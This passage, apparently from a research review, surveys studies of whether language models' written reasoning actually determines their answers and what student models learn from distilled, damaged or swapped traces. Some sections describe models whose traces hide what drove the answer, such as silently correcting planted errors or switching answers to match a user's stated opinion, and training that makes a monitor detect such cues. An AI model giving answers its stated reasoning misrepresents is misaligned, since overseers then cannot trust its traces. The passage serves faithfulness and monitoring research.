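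The researchers regard a response as ideal if the reasoning affects the answer and the hint does not. DeepSeek-R1 met this standard on three-digit multiplication. Random written steps lowered its accuracy from 99% to 65.2%, while accuracy was 98.8% with random thinking and 98.2% with the hint. The thinking may still have been useful, because the written steps that followed it were intact and could have contained its results.

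QwQ-32B, trained almost entirely by reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-R1, whose training combines reinforcement learning with other methods, each met the standard on five of six tasks. Three students distilled from DeepSeek-R1 each met it on three tasks. Fu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves the causal structure of reasoning and that distillation doesn't.

However, replacing the distilled students' reasoning had a statistically significant effect in 17 of the 18 combinations of student and task, so the students were not ignoring it. Most of their failures occurred because the false hint also had an effect, often a small one. For the 32-billion-parameter student, the hint's average effect was 2.5% of the largest possible drop in accuracy, compared with 5.3% for an ordinary instruction-tuned model built on the same base.

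A more direct comparison used one small base model, Qwen2.5-3B, and one set of mathematics problems. The distilled version scored higher than the version trained by reinforcement learning on a standard mathematics test, but lower when the questions contained irrelevant numbers. For example, one question about the value of a function also stated that a = 7 and b = −5. This is good evidence that, at least for this model, distillation left the student more dependent on superficial features of the question than reinforcement learning did.

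In contrast, Han and colleagues found that reinforcement learning after SFT made reasoning less faithful. The share of responses that passed their test, RFEval, fell from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Four students distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had pass rates of 56% to 64%, above the 50% average for all the models.

RFEval fails a model that silently corrects a planted false argument. Fu and colleagues measured only whether their changes affected accuracy, so their test would not detect a silent correction. Reinforcement learning could plausibly encourage silent correction, because the model still receives the full reward for a correct answer.

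Whether the task requires reasoning also matters. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at every token and scored how much the probability of its final answer at each cut differed from the probability after the full trace. If the answer is already settled after the first sentence, most cuts barely change its probability and the score is close to zero. When they trained another three-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on 40 tasks, the score fell on 19 of them.

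On tasks where the reasoning ended up with little influence on the answer, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. The score rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to make a model use its reasoning mainly when it can't earn the reward otherwise. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a similar case where a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems with hints drifted towards taking the answer from the hint.

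Yu and colleagues also found that a small amount of SFT on good traces before reinforcement learning substantially increased the influence of the reasoning on the model's answers. Imitating good traces can therefore help make a model's answers depend on its reasoning.

Comparing models' internal activity with their written reasoning doesn't show a consistent effect of distillation either. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used internal activity to estimate when a model had settled on the correct answer, and checked whether its trace had stated that answer yet. The two matched on 72.4% of steps for Qwen2.5-7B and 71.9% for its counterpart distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model had a higher match rate than its counterpart at 14 billion parameters (55.7% against 50.1%) but a lower one at 32 billion (55.7% against 66.3%).

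Across the models tested, replacing text written after the answer had settled changed accuracy by only 0.2 points. That text may be padding, or it may be a check that would have mattered if the answer had been wrong.

### Training a model to admit the shortcut

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) try to make the trace reveal whatever determined the answer. They add a cue to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and run the model with and without it. A simulator reads the trace written with the cue and predicts the model's answer without the cue. Training reinforces traces that lead to a correct prediction. When a trace misleads the simulator, the model rewrites it to acknowledge the cue's influence.

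After this training, a monitor that read the traces of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b detected 87% of the cases where a cue had changed the answer on a test of logical entailment, up from 12%. False alarms stayed below 3%, and task accuracy usually changed by no more than one or two points. On more general changes to the questions, the simulator's predictions improved by only about two points. The training also barely helped with cues that argued against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect.

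In one example, the trained model first writes that eating a husband's last doughnut was wrong, then writes that it will change its answer to match the user's opinion. The trace now discloses the opinion's influence, but the answer still depends on that opinion. This method changes only what the model writes in its trace, whereas SCOTT tries to change what the answer depends on. A student's traces could therefore become much more faithful without any reduction in its causal confusion.

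### Following the text without following the logic

If editing a trace changes the answer, the answer depends on the text, but the student may not be using the argument. Many rationales state their conclusion outright, so a student trained on SCOTT's counterfactual examples can learn just to repeat that conclusion. PINTO reduces this problem by writing a rationale for every option. Yu and colleagues remove explicit statements of the answer before a second model judges whether the reasoning is sufficient.

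The multiplication example shows that a simple edit can mislead. A trace works out 17 × 24 in three steps, 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408. A researcher edits the trace and makes the student answer immediately. One student adds the partial products, another copies the last number in the trace, and a third recalls the product from the question alone.

| Edit | Student that adds | Student that copies | Student that recalls |
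|---|---|---|---|
| Change 408 to 418 | 408 | 418 | 408 |
| Change 68 to 58 and delete the addition | 398 | 58 | 408 |

Only the copying student changes its answer after the first edit. A test that counts any change as evidence of reasoning would pass the copying student and fail the one that adds. The second edit distinguishes all three students because it removes the stated conclusion but leaves numbers from which a student can still calculate one.

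Random replacements are even harder to interpret. In Fu and colleagues' tests, random steps reduced GPT-4's accuracy on multiplication from 81.6% to 4%. GPT-4 may have needed the partial products, or it may have copied a number from the random steps. Scrambled text is also unlike ordinary training data, so a drop in accuracy may partly reflect distributional shift. Rewording a trace while preserving its calculations would help separate these effects.

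The same limit applies when the evidence comes from a document. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) tests models on scientific papers by deleting evidence and by using pairs of documents that require different answers. It uses the results to measure how a model responds to evidence and does not infer how the model reasons internally. A trace may contain invalid steps even when the model needs it to answer correctly, so *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) checks the derivation separately from the answer, using grade-school mathematics problems whose steps a program can verify.

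## Training on damaged traces to see what the student learns from

To find which properties of the training traces make a student better at solving problems, researchers damage one property throughout the traces, train a student on the result and compare it with a student trained on intact traces. If a student improves as much without the word "Wait" in its training traces as with it, the word probably wasn't needed. Editing the traces a student writes after training doesn't show which properties of the training data helped it improve.

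The comparison can mislead even when the student didn't already have the skill. The damaged traces may still contain enough for the student to learn from, or the student may pick up a bad habit from them, such as stopping too early. A student trained on answers alone is therefore a useful second baseline, alongside the model's score before training.

### Random digits, missing keywords and shuffled steps

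Li and colleagues, who had trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on traces from DeepSeek-R1, also trained the same model on traces damaged in many ways. They took 4,618 mathematics traces with correct answers from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and made altered copies of the whole collection. In some copies they changed the content of the steps, by replacing digits with random ones or removing sentences with words such as "wait" and "but". In others they changed the arrangement, by using a language model to divide each trace into steps and then deleting steps, shuffling them or replacing them with steps from other traces. They also trained a student on an equal number of traces with wrong answers.

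They reported that average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 56.7% before training to 66.3% after training on intact traces, a gain of 9.6 points. However, the four scores they list for the original model average 54.2%, which makes the gain 12.1 points. The table shows how much of the gain each student kept under both calculations.

| Training traces | Average accuracy | Share of 9.6-point gain kept | Share of 12.1-point gain kept |
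|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 66.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 | 67% | 74% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 | 55% | 64% |
| All digits randomised | 2.7 | None | None |
| All keywords removed | 63.0 | 66% | 73% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 | 5% | 25% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | None | 16% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5 | None | None |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 | None | None |
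| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5 | None | None |

Li and colleagues conclude that a student learns from the structure of a trace, and that the content of its individual steps has little effect.

Some of these differences are too small to interpret. Each of the AIME's 30 problems is worth 3.3 points on that test and 0.8 points in the average. The student trained on wrong answers solved nine AIME problems instead of twelve, which accounts for 2.5 of the 3.2 points its average fell. Removing a fifth of the keywords also gave a lower average (62.3%) than removing all of them (63.0%). The effect of shuffling, deleting or replacing steps is more convincing, because accuracy fell steadily as the share of altered steps rose.

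Students trained on damaged traces still wrote like reasoning models, which shows that a student can learn the vocabulary of self-correction without learning to correct mistakes. Li and colleagues report that after training with 67% of the steps deleted, the student used reasoning keywords 45 times as often as the original model, but its accuracy was lower. The true increase may be much larger, since their counts show almost no such keywords in the original model's responses. The student trained on fully shuffled traces wrote an average of 210 keywords per AIME problem, compared with 143 for the student trained on intact traces, and solved seven problems instead of twelve. Over 92% of its responses opened with a phrase such as "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

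The deletion results are harder to interpret. Deleting every step left only a worked solution, and the student's AIME responses shrank to about 620 tokens. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues trained the same model on short solutions from a public collection. Its scores fell on all four tests, including a drop from 84.8% to 70.4% on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Some of the harm from deletion may therefore come from training a capable model on short solutions, regardless of what the deleted steps contained.

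### Why random errors do little harm

The collapse between 70% and 100% of digits randomised makes sense given how often the correct digit still appears in the traces. Suppose the original digit is 8, and each digit has a 70% chance of being replaced by one drawn at random from 0 to 9. The student then sees an 8 with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and each of the other nine digits with probability 0.07. The correct digit is still about five times as likely as any other, so a student that writes its most probable digit can still write the correct one. When every digit is random, each has a probability of 0.1, and the student can't learn which is correct.

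The experiment shows that a student can learn from correct numbers mixed with a lot of noise, especially if it could already do arithmetic, but not that correct numbers are unimportant. Random errors also offer no consistent wrong pattern to learn, just as a brake light that flickered at random would not have misled a driving policy.

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared small models trained on larger models' traces with small models trained on correct solutions written by people. On competition mathematics, Gemma-2-2B did better after training on the larger model's traces than on the human solutions, even when every trace ended in a wrong answer. Chandra and colleagues suggest that these traces still contained many valid steps, and that text written by a similar model was closer to what the student would have written itself.

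However, they found that training on wrong-answer traces gave much worse results than training on correct ones on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must reach a target number using each of three or four given numbers exactly once. Their models could hardly do this before training. Three of them reached 16% to 21% after training on wrong-answer traces, but 34% to 38% after training on traces with correct answers. The correctness of the training data seems to matter more when the student has little skill to start with.

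Systematic errors also do more harm than random ones. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) studied the mistakes of a one-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics and built similar mistakes into its training traces. For example, they changed a division into a multiplication and recalculated every later step to match. As the share of corrupted traces rose from zero to 100%, average accuracy after SFT fell from 43.6% to 13.8%, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right.

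Faulty steps don't explain all of this decline. Misra and colleagues made the final answer wrong in two of the three versions of their data, and the worst results came from attaching a wrong answer to a correct trace. That combination trains the student to ignore its reasoning when it gives the final answer.

### Traces from a different maze

Natural-language traces are difficult to check, and a pretrained model may already know how to do the task. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by training models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on traces from A*, a standard search algorithm. The task was to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid.

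A* keeps a list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored from. At each step it picks the cell n with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start to n, and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance from n to the goal, ignoring walls. A cell four moves from the start that is three columns and two rows from the goal has f = 4 + 5 = 9. The trace records each cell that the algorithm adds to the list or finishes exploring, with its coordinates and both costs. A program can replay a model's trace and reject it if any line breaks the rules, for example by entering a wall.

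Valmeekam and colleagues trained one model on correct traces, another on the correct paths alone, and a third on swapped traces, where each maze kept its correct path but was given the complete A* trace of a different maze. The training set had 500,000 mazes, all made by Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. The test mazes came from five generators.

| Test mazes | Paths only: accuracy | Correct traces: accuracy | Correct traces: valid traces among correct paths | Swapped traces: accuracy |
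|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (as in training) | 10.0 | 79.9 | 97.7 | 83.3 |
| Kruskal (no loops) | 6.9 | 83.2 | 97.2 | 85.0 |
| Depth-first (no loops, long corridors) | 0.0 | 54.0 | 92.0 | 52.6 |
| Caves with loops | 0.1 | 0.0 | n/a | 11.7 |
| Randomly placed walls | 0.0 | 0.0 | n/a | 0.2 |

Training on swapped traces raised accuracy on familiar mazes from 10.0% to 83.3%, although none of the traces this model wrote was valid for the maze it was given. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on mazes with randomly placed walls. The model trained on swapped traces solved 89.1% of these mazes and 95.4% of caves, while the model trained on correct traces solved 56.2% and 62.1%. Repeating the training from a different random starting point gave a similar gap.

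Invalid traces may help here because they are easier to write. A model that imitates A* on the actual maze has to keep track of a long search, and a mistake in the search can make the path wrong. A model trained on swapped traces can write any plausible search and then give the path. Valmeekam and colleagues' error counts fit this explanation. Across the five test sets, malformed text was the first error in 31% to 36% of traces from the models trained on correct traces, but in only 4% to 10% from those trained on swapped ones.

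The model trained on swapped traces bypasses its trace, in the sense described earlier, but it isn't causally confused. The traces in its training data were unrelated to the paths, so ignoring the trace when choosing a path was correct.

### Longer searches, mixed data and reinforcement learning

If the model trained on correct traces had learned A* itself, it could handle a longer search by repeating the same steps. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on 50,000 mazes whose A* traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, 35.0% of those with traces of 3,500 to 4,000 tokens, and 16.2% of those with traces of 4,000 to 4,500. Across the same three ranges, the share of correct paths that came after a valid trace fell from 87.9% to 61.7% and then to 51.8%.

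How closely the model's trace lengths follow A*'s also depends on whether the mazes resemble its training data. For the model trained on Wilson mazes, the rank correlation between its trace lengths and A*'s was 0.98 on Wilson mazes but 0.02 on mazes with randomly placed walls. Given 100 empty grids, where A* needs very little search, the model solved only five and often wrote until it ran out of space.

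With 50,000 training mazes, accuracy fell when a minority of the traces were swapped, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. Models trained with a quarter, half and three quarters of the traces swapped solved 64.7%, 61.8% and 60.0% of Wilson mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of the traces matters more than their meaning. Alternatively, mixed data may train two methods at once, one that uses the trace and one that doesn't, leaving fewer examples for each.

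They then continued training with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for correct paths. On Wilson mazes, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6% for the model trained on correct traces and from 83.3% to 99.5% for the model trained on swapped ones. Trace validity in the correct-trace model stayed at about 98%. For the model trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The reward depended only on the path, so it did not favor a valid search if the model could find the path without one.

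Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A* traces written in English. They describe the results as largely consistent with those of their small models, but the comparison with training on paths alone was quite different.

| Test mazes | Paths only: accuracy | Correct traces: accuracy | Swapped traces: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
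| Depth-first | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Caves with loops | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |

Swapped traces were slightly worse than no traces on the first two types of maze and much worse on caves. Correct traces helped a great deal on depth-first mazes, and every correct path there came after a valid trace. The meaning of the traces therefore mattered for this model, at least on mazes somewhat unlike its training data. The model may already have been trained on maze problems, as Valmeekam and colleagues point out, which would explain why paths alone were enough for the familiar type.

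### Wrong evidence followed by the right answer

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested whether correct traces matter in question answering. Each trace had two parts that a program could check: the type of question and the facts needed to answer it. One question was where a man worked while he was also employed at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. A correct trace identifies the relation in time as "during" and quotes the fact that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. To make the incorrect version, the researchers used a wrong question type and irrelevant facts but kept the right answer.

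| Task | Student | Answers only: accuracy | Correct traces: accuracy | Incorrect traces: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA (overlapping events) | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO (web search questions) | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
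| bAbI (short reading puzzles) | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Bhambri and colleagues suggest that students learned the pattern of the traces rather than their meaning. For example, a student trained on incorrect traces could cite a job at a Royal Air Force college and still give a museum as its answer. The paper also reports that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems.

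These results are good evidence that a correct answer doesn't reliably indicate a correct trace. They are much weaker evidence about what makes traces useful, because training on answers alone beat training on correct traces in five of the seven comparisons. Traces helped substantially only for Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO, where correct traces helped more than incorrect ones.

The damage may also have been incomplete. On CoTemp QA, the two smaller students trained on irrelevant facts still scored 57% and 74% for choosing the right facts. On MARCO, they scored higher on this measure than the students trained on correct facts. Either the students recovered the relevant facts despite their training, or the measure was too lenient.

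Bhambri and colleagues also asked whether the traces that help a student are the ones that people find clear. They divided 100 people into four groups of 25, and each group rated one kind of trace on the same five questions, using a five-point scale. The four kinds were DeepSeek-R1's own traces, summaries of those traces, explanations of them, and the correct traces built by rule.

People found the rule-built traces much easier to follow than R1's. They rated how much the reasoning helped them understand the model's conclusion at 4.86 for the rule-built traces and 3.31 for R1's. They rated the mental demand at 2.31 for the rule-built traces and 4.65 for R1's. Yet students trained on R1's traces were the most accurate in every case except Qwen3-8B, and those trained on the rule-built traces were the least accurate.

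A trace that is tiring to read can still be valid, so these ratings can't show whether a student needs correct steps. The rule-built traces were also about 45 tokens long and had a fixed two-part form, whereas R1's could explore a question at length. The result still suggests that developers shouldn't choose training traces by how clear they look to a person.

### Why shuffling hurts when swapping may not

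Li and colleagues shuffled the steps within each trace, so the steps still concerned the right problem but no longer led from one to the next. This removed most or all of the benefit of training. Valmeekam and colleagues instead paired problems with whole traces from other problems, leaving the steps in order, and training kept all of its benefit.

| Edit | Do the steps follow from one another? | Are they about the right problem? | Result |
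|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled steps, Qwen2.5-32B | No | Yes | Most or all of the gain lost |
| Steps from other traces, Qwen2.5-32B | No | No | Worse than before training |
| Swapped maze traces, model trained from scratch | Yes | No | About as good as correct traces |
| Swapped maze traces, Qwen3-8B | Yes | No | Worse than training on paths alone |

The order of steps can't be the whole explanation, because swapped traces kept their steps in order in both maze experiments but helped in only one. In another comparison, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on synthetic grade-school problems that needed up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems that needed up to 23. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, and always answering zero would be correct about 15% of the time.

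| Training data | Accuracy at 15 operations | Accuracy at 20 operations | Accuracy at 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| Answers only | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped traces | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% of sentences scrambled | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |

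Averaged over all problems of up to 15 operations, the model trained on swapped traces was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the model trained on answers alone. The swapped-trace model solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, probably because it could do so without writing any useful working. It did worse on longer problems, which required useful working that it didn't write.

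Whether a student can do well despite training on irrelevant traces therefore seems to depend on how much of the task it can do without a trace. Li and colleagues tested their student on difficult competition problems, where a long sequence of connected steps is hard to replace. Mazes are easier in one respect, because the answer lists the path move by move and a model can work some of it out as it writes, whereas the answer to a grade-school math problem is a single number.

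The scrambled traces in this experiment also show that a trace can fail as a complete derivation and still contain most of the working that the model needs. The researchers put the words of the opening sentences in random order and left the rest unchanged. With 10% of sentences scrambled, no trace passed the validity check, but the model trained on them was as accurate as one trained on intact traces. The scrambled sentences still contained the numbers, and the later calculations were still readable.

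### What the student gets from a trace

Damaged traces may help by giving the model extra computation, but extra tokens alone are clearly not enough to improve performance. A model does a fixed amount of processing for each token, so writing more tokens before answering gives it more processing in total, whatever their content. This could account for the jump from 10.0% to 83.3% with swapped maze traces. But swapped traces gave no such benefit on grade-school problems or to Qwen3-8B. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the student trained on steps from other traces wrote over 5,000 tokens per problem and did worse than the original model, which wrote about 700 to 1,300.

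Swapped maze traces may also have helped during training. A model trained from scratch has to learn what coordinates are and which cells are next to each other. Even a trace from the wrong maze contains thousands of examples of both, while a path contains far fewer. A pretrained model would gain less from this, and Qwen3-8B did gain less. Valmeekam and colleagues' experiments can't separate this effect from that of extra computation, because the models trained on swapped traces also wrote them before answering. Training a model on swapped traces and then asking for the path immediately would help separate the two effects.

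Kambhampati and colleagues, including Valmeekam and Bhambri, propose instead that a model benefits from having a consistent pattern to fit, and that the text before an answer works like an addition to the prompt. This text makes a correct answer more likely but need not mean anything to a reader. They also cite Dualformer, a maze model that improved after training on A* traces with steps removed. This is weaker evidence for their view than results from swapped traces, because a shortened trace still describes the right maze.

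Misra and colleagues provide striking evidence that format matters. Reinforcement learning alone brought their model to 35.0% on grade-school mathematics. Fine-tuning it first on eight three-line examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, raised the result to 69.3%. Fine-tuning first on thousands of correct worked solutions gave 60.7%. The model could not have learned arithmetic from eight false sums, so the examples must have helped in some other way.

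Part of that contribution was presentation, since the scoring accepted an answer only after a specific marker. The model could also already solve many of the problems. With 32 attempts at each, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone solved 80.1%, and the other versions scored less than ten percentage points higher. The false sums probably helped the model lay out its work in a form that reinforcement learning could improve. Format can't explain Li and colleagues' results as easily, because their shuffled traces had much the same vocabulary and layout as the intact ones.

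A third explanation is that traces draw out skills the model already has. Li and colleagues' student reached similar accuracy when they updated fewer than 5% of its parameters, so the training may not have added much knowledge. They also gave the original models several attempts at each olympiad problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Across their student models, one attempt after fine-tuning was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 attempts before it. Models that gained little from repeated attempts also gained little from fine-tuning.

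Still, solving a problem in one attempt instead of eight is a real improvement. Without an answer key, the student has to recognise and abandon bad approaches itself, which it could plausibly learn from connected traces but not from shuffled ones. The explanation that training draws out earlier skills also can't apply to models trained from scratch, because they have no earlier skills.

Those models provide the best evidence that students learn part of the procedure itself. On problems with 20 operations, five more than any in training, the grade-school model trained on correct traces scored 83.3%, and the one trained only on answers scored 18.0%. Memorised answers or a familiar format wouldn't produce that difference. But the procedure became less reliable as problems grew longer. At 23 operations, 31.6% of the trace-trained model's correct answers followed an invalid trace. About half of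 those traces had no errors in form or arithmetic, and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities or defined one that wasn't in the problem.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* also found a shortcut in that procedure. The model normally calculated only the quantities it needed, which looked like planning. But every training problem asked for the quantity at the end of the chain of calculations, so "calculate what the question needs" and "calculate towards the end of the chain" gave the same trace. In the same way, braking for the pedestrian and braking when the brake light is on usually gave the same action.

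To separate the two rules, the researchers kept the text of each problem but asked for a different quantity. Among correctly answered problems that originally needed 20 operations, the share of traces with unnecessary calculations rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In problems with more irrelevant information, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities were steps towards answering the original question. The model had mostly learned to follow the question it was given, but it sometimes kept calculating towards the answer to the original one.

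## Copying the style, length and format of a teacher's reasoning

A student model can copy a surface feature, such as writing "Wait" as often as its teacher, without being causally confused. The word may have no effect on the student's answers, or it may help by prompting a check. It does harm only if the student writes it instead of checking. Trace length and step layout can also help, harm or have no effect, so each feature needs its own evidence.

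### Scripted hesitation

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, tried to reproduce the style of a reasoning model's traces using a model that had no special training in reasoning. They first examined about 17,000 successful traces from a reasoning model. These traces typically restate the problem, explore approaches, check results and combine them into a solution. Phrases such as "Wait", "Let me check", "What if" and "Now I see how" mark the moves between stages.

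They then wrote a prompt that told GPT-4o to work through the same stages, use such phrases and backtrack as much as possible. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each had up to five attempts at questions from the same pool, which covered mathematics, science, logic and coding. After discarding wrong answers, Lippmann and Yang trained three students on about 18,000 traces from each teacher. They also trained students on GPT-4o's traces after GPT-4o-mini had altered them to end in wrong answers, and on questions and answers alone. The table averages each student's scores on MATH500, the 2024 AIME and GPQA Diamond.

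| Training data | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Ministral (8B) | Qwen2.5 (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 30.5 | 47.5 |
| Answers only | 24.7 | 33.2 | 49.5 |
| Scripted traces, wrong answers | 28.9 | 37.6 | 52.7 |
| Scripted traces, correct answers | 36.7 | 48.4 | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1's traces | 41.0 | 50.1 | 66.1 |

The scripted traces produced between 73% and 91% of the gain that R1's traces did. Scripted traces with wrong answers still produced 28% to 36% of that gain. Lippmann and Yang conclude that distilled reasoning relies heavily on surface patterns.

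The experiment doesn't separate those patterns from the reasoning, however, because the scripted traces contain both. Lippmann and Yang acknowledge that even in the wrong-answer traces, the reasoning is correct until the answer. They also told GPT-4o to test its intermediate results, and their prompt raised its score on MATH500 from 75.4% to 81.2%. The prompt therefore seems to have changed how GPT-4o solved problems as well as how it wrote. A student trained on GPT-4o's ordinary step-by-step solutions would have been a useful comparison. If it had done as well as the others, that would have shown that the hesitation was unnecessary.

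After training on the scripted traces, the largest student also solved 14 of the 30 AIME problems, whereas its teacher, GPT-4o, solved only 5 with the same script. The student can't simply have copied the ability to solve the nine or more problems that GPT-4o failed, so the training probably helped it use skills it already had. A style that does this is useful, so adopting it isn't causal confusion.

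### Banning the words that a student has copied

If a student has learned only when to write "wait", preventing it from writing the word should barely hurt its performance, and it shouldn't use other words to do the same job. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, tested this with a student that had closely copied R1's vocabulary. They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-32B on R1's responses to 920 past AIME problems, including the roughly 15% of responses that were wrong. The student often used words such as "wait" and "maybe", while a model trained from the same base by reinforcement learning hardly used them.

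The researchers then prevented the student from writing a list of these words, including "wait", "perhaps", "alternatively" and "but".

| Test | Before distillation | Student | Student with words banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 61.2 | 50.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 52.9 | 38.0 |
| HMMT 2025 (school competition) | 1.9 | 34.6 | 26.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.9 | 60.0 | 56.0 |
| MATH500 | 70.1 | 93.8 | 91.7 |

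The restricted student kept between two thirds and nine tenths of its gain, and lost the most on the hardest tests. (The paper also gives the unrestricted AIME 2025 score as 50.0%, which barely changes that range.) In one example, the restricted student switched to Chinese to write that its method might be slow and that a larger answer might exist. GPT-4o counted how often each response tried another approach and how often the student reflected on its own progress. On the 2024 AIME, the first count fell from 7.9 to 4.4 per response and the second from 7.6 to 4.6.

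This is fairly good evidence that the student had learned to reconsider, and that the habit didn't depend on particular English words. Learning only the frequency of "wait" wouldn't explain why the student expressed the same thought in Chinese. But the counts don't measure how often reconsidering caught an error. The ban also covered "but" and "me", so some of the lost accuracy may come from having to write without common words.

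This fits the earlier findings that internal features active before "wait" influence what a student does next, and that Li and colleagues' student kept most of its gain when "wait" and words like it were absent from its training traces. So these words seem to help, but the behaviour they usually introduce can still occur without them.

### Teaching with an awkward style

If students benefit from copying a good style, copying a bad one should limit their improvement. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, tried using a bad style as a defence against unauthorised distillation. They took the idea from Lippmann and Yang, who found that R1's original traces did at least as well as scripted ones in all nine comparisons. Ngo and Chattopadhyay incorrectly describe this result as showing that the scripted traces worked better.

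The teacher, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, wrote in four unusual styles: an informal stream of thought, dense technical jargon, a solution with a digression into an irrelevant problem, and a solution with a false start that the teacher later corrected. Training on an equal mix of these styles lowered three students' accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school problems by 9% to just over 11%, compared with training on ordinary traces. Qwen3-8B, a stronger student, lost about 6% to 7%. The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice questions.

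Digressions alone reduced one student's accuracy on GSM8K by 32%, even though the teacher's accuracy was highest when it digressed. A trace that leads the teacher to the right answer can therefore still be a poor example for a student.

This harm can't all be attributed to style, because a digression also changes the content of a trace. Ngo and Chattopadhyay's attempts to repair the traces help separate the two. A paraphrasing program that replaced words and reordered sentences left the students' accuracy low. When a stronger language model removed the irrelevant sentences and made the tone plain, while keeping every calculation in order, the students could learn from the traces again. The digressions and false starts probably did more damage than the vocabulary, although the paraphrasing program may have introduced new problems.

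The students were about as accurate when up to half of their training responses had an altered style as when none did. A student that copies a digression is imitating its teacher correctly, so its lower score is a sign of bad demonstrations. It would be causally confused if it relied on the digression to predict a step that the teacher had based on something else.

### Ten worked solutions

A very small training set can't teach a student much mathematics, so it can show how much of the student's improvement comes from learning the form of a solution. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that was already strong in mathematics, on ten worked solutions for each of five tests. Its average score rose from 37.8% to 64.0%. The result hardly depended on which ten solutions they used. Over five random selections, the score on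 MATH500 averaged 81.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

Yang and colleagues attribute most of this gain to learning a format, by which they mean the whole step-by-step solution and not just its layout. They also trained the model on ten examples damaged in various ways.

| Ten training examples | Average score | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 64.0 | 100% |
| Wrong final answers | 62.6 | 94% |
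| Steps in the wrong order | 52.4 | 56% |
| Garbled characters | 51.6 | 53% |
| Steps that don't match the answer | 46.7 | 34% |
| Answers only | 8.3 | None |

The wrong answers did little harm, as one would expect if the model already knew how to calculate. But disordered or garbled steps removed almost half of the gain, so looking like a worked solution wasn't enough for the full gain. Training on answers alone gave very poor results, presumably because those ten examples taught the model to answer without writing out steps, and it could solve few problems that way. Writing out the steps gives the model the opportunity to do the calculation here, rather than replacing it.

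The improvement also depended on what the model could already do. The next table shows each model's average score on six tests before and after training on the ten correct solutions, along with the score of its fully instruction-tuned version.

| Model | Before | After ten solutions | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.1 | 46.9 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.5 | 57.3 | 61.0 |
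| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 9.9 | 10.2 | 37.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6 | 11.2 | 38.9 |
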